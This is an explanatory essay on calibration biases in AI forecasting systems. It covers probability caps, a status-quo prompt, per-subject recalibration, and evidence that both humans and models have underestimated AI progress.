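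Many developers set a minimum and maximum probability, which is the opposite of extremizing at the ends of the scale. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. About 38% of the winners limited their forecasts this way. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% among the other winners.

The logarithmic score explains why. Suppose a bot forecasts 1% where a rival forecasts 5%. The bot gains about 4 points on the rival if the event doesn't happen but loses 161 if it does. One miss cancels the gains from 39 successes, so the lower forecast scores better on average only if these events happen less than 2.5% of the time. If a bot sometimes misreads questions, the events it puts at 1% could easily happen more often than that. Metaculus reports that bots often mistake open questions for settled ones and submit nearly certain forecasts. One developer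 lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

Limits on a bot's forecasts can produce the same pattern as the favourite–longshot bias. A bot with a minimum of 5% gives too high a probability to events whose real chance is 1%, just as bettors do, but its developer may have chosen the limit to guard against software errors. Murphy's system also restricts submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%. A researcher looking for inherited bias would need to examine the forecasts before any limit is applied.

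Metaculus found a correlation of 0.48 between capping and score among the prize winners (p = 0.005), but this does not show that caps improve scores. Careful developers may both set caps and make fewer errors. The survey also covered many features, some of which will correlate with performance by chance. In the spring 2026 survey, four of 33 features had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

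Capping and extremizing can be used together. A developer could move a forecast of 70% to 81% because the model's mid-range forecasts are too close to 50%, and still cap forecasts at 97% because the model sometimes makes serious mistakes. A single calibration slope can't represent both corrections. The slope that moves 70% to 81% is √3, and it also moves 95% to 99.4%, which is above the cap.

### A prompt that favours the status quo

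Some biases come from the instructions a model is given. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, giving different models the same standard prompt. In it, Metaculus tells each model to state the outcome if nothing changes, then to describe one way the answer could be No and one way it could be Yes. It also tells them that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

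Telling a model to favour the status quo is often useful. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournament resolved No, and No is usually the status quo on questions about whether something new will happen. The instruction could therefore offset the lean towards Yes that Spiro found in older models. But it would raise the probability of Yes on a question about whether a leader will stay in office. Its effect could also differ by subject, improving forecasts where change is rare and worsening them in a fast-moving crisis.

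If all 65 bots underestimated the chance of change, the prompt would be as plausible a cause as the models' training data. Running the same models with and without the instruction would help distinguish the two causes.

Metaculus tried more directly to make a model forecast like people by tuning a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. This worked, but the tuned prompt scored lower in the autumn 2025 tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original prompt. Old community predictions or an unrepresentative set of questions might explain the lower score, but Metaculus has not tested either explanation.

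### One correction for two subjects

A correction fitted to all questions together can miss large errors in individual subjects. Suppose a model has a calibration slope of 1.5 in one subject and 0.7 in another, with no lean towards Yes or No. Le found similar slopes for Kalshi's political prices 12 to 24 hours before the close and for its weather prices in the last hour, respectively. The table shows how often events would happen at each forecast probability in each subject and in an equal mix of the two.

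| Forecast | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.7 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| 70% | 78% | 64% | 71% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% | 81% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 89% |

The combined forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated, so a single fitted slope would be close to 1 and would barely change them. But an 80% forecast should be about 89% in the first subject and 73% in the second. Correcting each subject separately would improve the Brier score of the 80% forecasts by about 0.007, slightly more than Alur and colleagues gained from their fixed correction.

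Murphy came closest to testing this on real forecasts, using 791 outcomes from nine ForecastBench sources. The method fitted one slope for all sources and a separate intercept adjustment for each, with a penalty that kept the adjustments small.

This brought no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the results for an older model, Kimi K2.5, were more promising. Murphy measured them with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Without the crowd's forecast, ordinary recalibration raised Kimi's index by 1.48 points, and recalibration with source adjustments raised it by 1.80. With the crowd's forecast, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. At an index of about 70, one point corresponds to a Brier improvement of about 0.006, so the source adjustments added little to ordinary recalibration. These results were preliminary.

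Murphy's method could not correct the two subjects in the example, because it gives every source the same slope and adjusts only the intercept. Sources also don't correspond to subjects, since a single source, Polymarket, covers politics, sport and much else. In Murphy's main set-up, a statistical program made the DBnomics forecasts without a language model, so the underconfidence Murphy reports there may not be a language model's bias.

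Fitting a separate slope for each subject takes many more questions. If a model's forecasts are spread around 50% about as widely as Claude's were on KalshiBench, around 150 questions per subject would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as that between slopes of 1.5 and 0.7. Estimating one subject's slope to within 0.2 would take about 460 questions, and to within 0.1 about 1,800. These figures are minimums because questions about the same event provide less independent evidence.

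FutureEval's spring tournament had about 170 yes-or-no questions, or roughly ten per category. With ten questions, the fitted slope for a perfectly calibrated category would typically be off by about 0.7. Correcting for that slope could create an error larger than either of the two errors in the example. Combining the forecasts of all 173 bots would not solve the problem, because they all forecast the same outcomes.

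A compromise is to move each subject's slope only part of the way from the overall slope to its own estimate. If true slopes typically differ from the overall slope by 0.3, the slope for a subject with 100 questions should move about 65% of the way, but the slope for a subject with ten questions only about 16%. So with ten questions on politics, the best correction for political forecasts would be close to the one for all subjects together.

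## Forecasts about AI made by AI

Most people who forecast AI progress in recent years underestimated it, and language models learned from what those people wrote. The few results for models on AI questions suggest that models underestimate it too. But the main tournaments don't report AI questions separately, so it is unclear whether models inherited the error.

### The human record

Metaculus's AI Progress tournament asked forecasters to predict numbers, such as benchmark scores and hardware prices, by assigning probabilities to a range of possible values. About 70% of the final forecasts did better than an even spread over the whole permitted range. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two-thirds of the time.

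Forecasters probably underestimated progress on benchmarks. Their biggest errors on computing came from a jump in graphics chip prices, which pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners probably explain. The benchmark error is therefore better evidence of a lasting bias than the computing errors.

Forecasters made the same error on benchmarks in a larger exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that later occurred.

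| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four scores were higher than the forecasters had expected. One mistaken belief about the pace of language models could explain these errors, so they are not independent. The same forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, however. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The direction of human error therefore depends on the subject.

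It also depends on who is forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
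| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Progress then exceeded even optimistic forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. His article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic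 to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years.

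*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, did predict faster gains than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later put the figure at about 75%. Both worked on the scenario, but finding that their own predictions were too fast is hardly self-serving.

Forecasters may also have started to correct for their past underestimation of AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but in spring 2026 their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Adding a fixed correction for past underestimation now could overshoot, especially if progress slows.

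### Too many events, too little progress

A forecaster can expect too many announced events to happen on time and also expect too little measured progress. The release of a particular model by June depends on one company keeping to its schedule, but any company can push the record on a benchmark past 80%.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 30% chance of scoring above 80% on a benchmark this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Someone who pictures one typical company and answers 30% will badly underestimate the chance that the record passes 80%. The same person may also believe the companies' launch plans and give each release a 60% chance of arriving on time when only 40% do.

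There is much less evidence that forecasters put too much faith in announcements than that they underestimate progress. In Spiro's data, models and people forecasting before ChatGPT both overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points, but this is based on a few questions, not all of them about AI. The 421 survey respondents overestimated public concern, which is a social effect rather than an announcement. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and other weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts for these announced events were, if anything, too low.

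Combining release questions with benchmark questions can hide errors in both. For example, a model might forecast 60% on fifty release questions, of which 40% resolve Yes, and 50% on fifty benchmark questions, of which 70% resolve Yes. Its forecasts are 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, so the average difference between forecast and outcome is zero, and a correction based on that average would change nothing.

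A model that underestimates AI progress will appear to lean towards No when asked whether AI will pass a threshold, and towards Yes when asked whether a benchmark will remain unsolved. If it also leans towards Yes whatever the question, it could seem well calibrated on thresholds while still underestimating progress. Asking each question both ways would separate these two errors, neither of which is the favourite–longshot bias.

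### How models do on AI questions

FutureEval includes questions about AI. One from spring 2026, on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, resolved Yes. But Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* breaks down scores by question type, not subject, so it doesn't report accuracy or calibration on questions about AI. ForecastBench's overall scores don't separate out these questions either. That models nearly match skilled humans on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that they match them on questions about AI.

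Metaculus' published list of the bots' biggest wins and losses includes a question about AI, which asked whether a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 in a tournament in early 2025. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the Pros gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots 81%, and it happened. The Pros knew that two of the bots were then ranked 277th and 299th. The bots relied on general optimism about AI, and were right partly because they had not found those rankings, which would have made 81% hard to defend.

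In other cases, AI forecasters have made the same error as humans. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. He cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so this miss alone is weak evidence of bias. Repeated misses are stronger evidence, although Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. Even a real pattern could exist because progress surprised everyone, rather than because models learned the error from people.

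Models also tend to date scientific advances too late. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test built from 4,760 advances in eight fields, including AI, in which models predicted whether an advance would happen, how, and when. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time, but it was right about whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It dated advances 9.5 months too late on average, and GPT-4o dated them almost three years too late.

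At least part of this delay arises because the researchers asked only about advances that had already happened. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A well-calibrated forecaster would give a median date five years from now. If researchers test only the advances that arrived in the first two years, which took one year on average, the forecasts will look four years too late. Llama 3.3 had the smallest average delay in the study, 4.9 months, but the lowest accuracy on the other two tasks (multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions), so earlier dates were evidently not a sign of better understanding.

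The yes-or-no results have a similar complication, because the false claims were altered versions of true ones. In an example about painkillers, the true claim was longer and more specific than the false one. GPT-5.4 rejected the true claim because such an exact finding seemed unlikely, and accepted the vaguer false one. This reasoning is sensible for most claims, but it fails when the unlikely details come from a real paper.

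Models do better at predicting AI experiments, a narrower task with more data. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) draws on 2,653 records of real experiments, which took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Each record describes a change to how an AI system was trained or run, and the resulting gain or loss. Claude Opus 5 ranked changes it had not seen by their predicted effects, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true rankings across five research settings. The correlation rose to 0.77 after the model read records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

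Adding records helped far more than using more reasoning effort. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Records from other settings also helped, though less. In one of these tests, they improved the ranking but made the predicted sizes of the gains about 8% less accurate. A model can therefore be good at choosing which experiment to run but poor at predicting how much progress it will bring.

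Training on past results can have a similar effect. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a benchmark. Training on earlier pairs raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the initial 20% probably reflects unusable or lopsided answers as well as poor judgement. Both experiments suggest that models lack relevant examples more than they lack reasoning ability. But neither measures whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and models can learn much more easily from experiments that finish in days than from forecasts for 2035.

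### Why AI is a hard subject for a model

A model's knowledge of AI stops where its training data end, and few subjects change as quickly. For a model whose training data ended in early December 2024, the FrontierMath record would be 2%. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to about 24% that month, and less than two years later it was 94%. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from daily news, on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

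Search can return the latest record, but a model may instead search by name for the system that was best in its training data and find an old score. Even if it finds the latest record, it may not revise its estimate of how quickly records are broken.

Base rates help forecasters in most subjects but can mislead them about AI. If a benchmark score has gone from 2% to 4% in three months, adding two points a quarter gives 10% after another nine months, while doubling every quarter gives 32%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low for two reasons. He thought in added points, and he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Doubling can't continue as a score nears 100%, so neither rule works in every case.

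FutureEval's instruction to favour the status quo can make this worse. When a benchmark's record is broken every few months, the status quo is steady change, and a model that treats it as "no new record" will underestimate progress.

There are also few long-range forecasts to learn from. Only 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament have known answers, and the next group resolves in 2030. Accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with participants' beliefs about existential risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

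The outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated. If progress speeds up, models pass thresholds in mathematics, coding and computer use at about the same time. A hundred such questions whose errors have an average correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information about a forecaster's average error as five independent questions. A model could score very well or very badly on all hundred because of a single judgement about the pace of progress.

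### From a stale record to an updated forecast

Time horizons illustrate these problems in an actual forecast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. Suppose a model had to forecast that day whether any system would reach three hours by the end of the year.

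The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters for the end of 2026. Growing from 1.5 hours to either of these human forecasts in the remaining 8.4 months would mean doubling roughly every seven months.

Suppose the model's training data ended a year earlier. At that growth rate, the latest record in the data would be about 27 minutes. If the model's forecast starts from this figure as if it were current, reaching three hours takes 2.7 doublings, but the forecast has only 1.2 expected by the end of the year. The table shows the resulting forecast and how it changes with better information. The forecasts in the table assume that the number of doublings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6.

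| Information used | Starting record | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Doublings expected | Chance of three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record, treated as current | 27 minutes | 7 months | 2.7 | 1.2 | under 1% |
| Current record | 1.5 hours | 7 months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 63% |
| Current record and a faster pace | 1.5 hours | 5 months | 1.0 | 1.7 | 87% |

Looking up one number moves the forecast from almost impossible to more likely than not. Raising it further to 87% requires judging that progress has sped up, which is harder to check. A forecaster who weighted the two growth rates equally would say 75%.

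The serious mistake is to treat an old record as current. Using the old record would have done little harm if the model had accounted for its date. Extrapolating from 27 minutes over the full 20 months gives 2.9 expected doublings, slightly more than the 2.7 needed. Even with more uncertainty for the longer period, the forecast would be about 57%.

On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the answer was Yes within three weeks. One outcome can't show whether 63% or 87% was the better forecast, but it does show how quickly an AI forecast can go out of date. The panel's survey was still open when the record doubled, and its medians for December were barely above the May result. From 3.1 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. If Mythos was simply ahead of the trend, the best estimate is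 between that and the original 3.4 hours.

### When to rely on these forecasts

The case for using AI forecasters is that they are nearly as accurate as skilled humans on ordinary questions, and are also fast and cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Being able to repeat a forecast the same afternoon is useful in AI, where the record can double while a survey is under way.

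The best AI systems nearly match superforecasters, but both fall well short of perfect foresight. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench and the best AI systems score 68.8. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford also argues that forecasting is useful beyond the forecast itself because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, which they skip if they get an $8 answer instead.

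The evidence is weakest for the AI questions that matter most to policy, many of which are conditional. For example, a government might ask how the risk of an AI disaster would change if it paused the training of larger models. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind the best humans.

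Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. For example, if governments are most likely to order a pause after a serious accident, disasters could be more common in futures with a pause, even if pausing makes them less likely. The institute is testing whether models can distinguish a decision's effects from outcomes that are merely correlated with it. It uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game that, unlike the real world, researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

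For unprecedented events, there may be no useful record. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, and a system from another company, Preseen, gave 2.2%. The two also agreed closely on respiratory infections, at 7% and 8.8%. However, they may share models, news sources and ways of reasoning, and so make the same errors. Agreement between AI systems is therefore weak confirmation, and switching to a third model may add less than giving one of the two systems different evidence.

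The blogger had hoped for such a treaty and rejected the low forecasts as outside what these systems do well. That may be right, but the same argument is easy to make against any unwelcome forecast. Users can guard against this by deciding, before they see a system's answers, which kinds of question they will trust it on.

The best basis for that decision is the system's calibration on AI questions that resolved after its training data ended. Questions about releases and announcements need a separate check from questions about benchmark scores, because errors on the two kinds can cancel when averaged together. Forty independent questions of one kind would typically measure the average error to within about 6 points, but AI questions are rarely independent. Including the current record, its date and several earlier records in the prompt may also help, since Wang and colleagues found that past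 results helped a model more than extra reasoning did.

Simple trend lines are hard for forecasters to beat. Over all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat one, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly do so. In October 2025, the trend in ForecastBench scores pointed to AI matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported probable parity in July 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. That forecast may still prove right, since it was about beating the benchmark rather than matching it, but the trend line pointed to an earlier date.

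Human forecasts are a useful second comparison, preferably from AI specialists as well as superforecasters, because the specialists did better at forecasting AI benchmarks in 2022. If a model forecasts much slower progress than both the specialists and the trend suggest, it may be relying on an outdated record, which is the first thing to check. If it has the current figures and still forecasts slower progress, its reasons deserve attention, because trends sometimes end. For a decision that depends on events in the 2030s, the model's near-term forecasts are more useful than its distant ones because they will resolve soon enough to show whether it is judging the pace of progress accurately.
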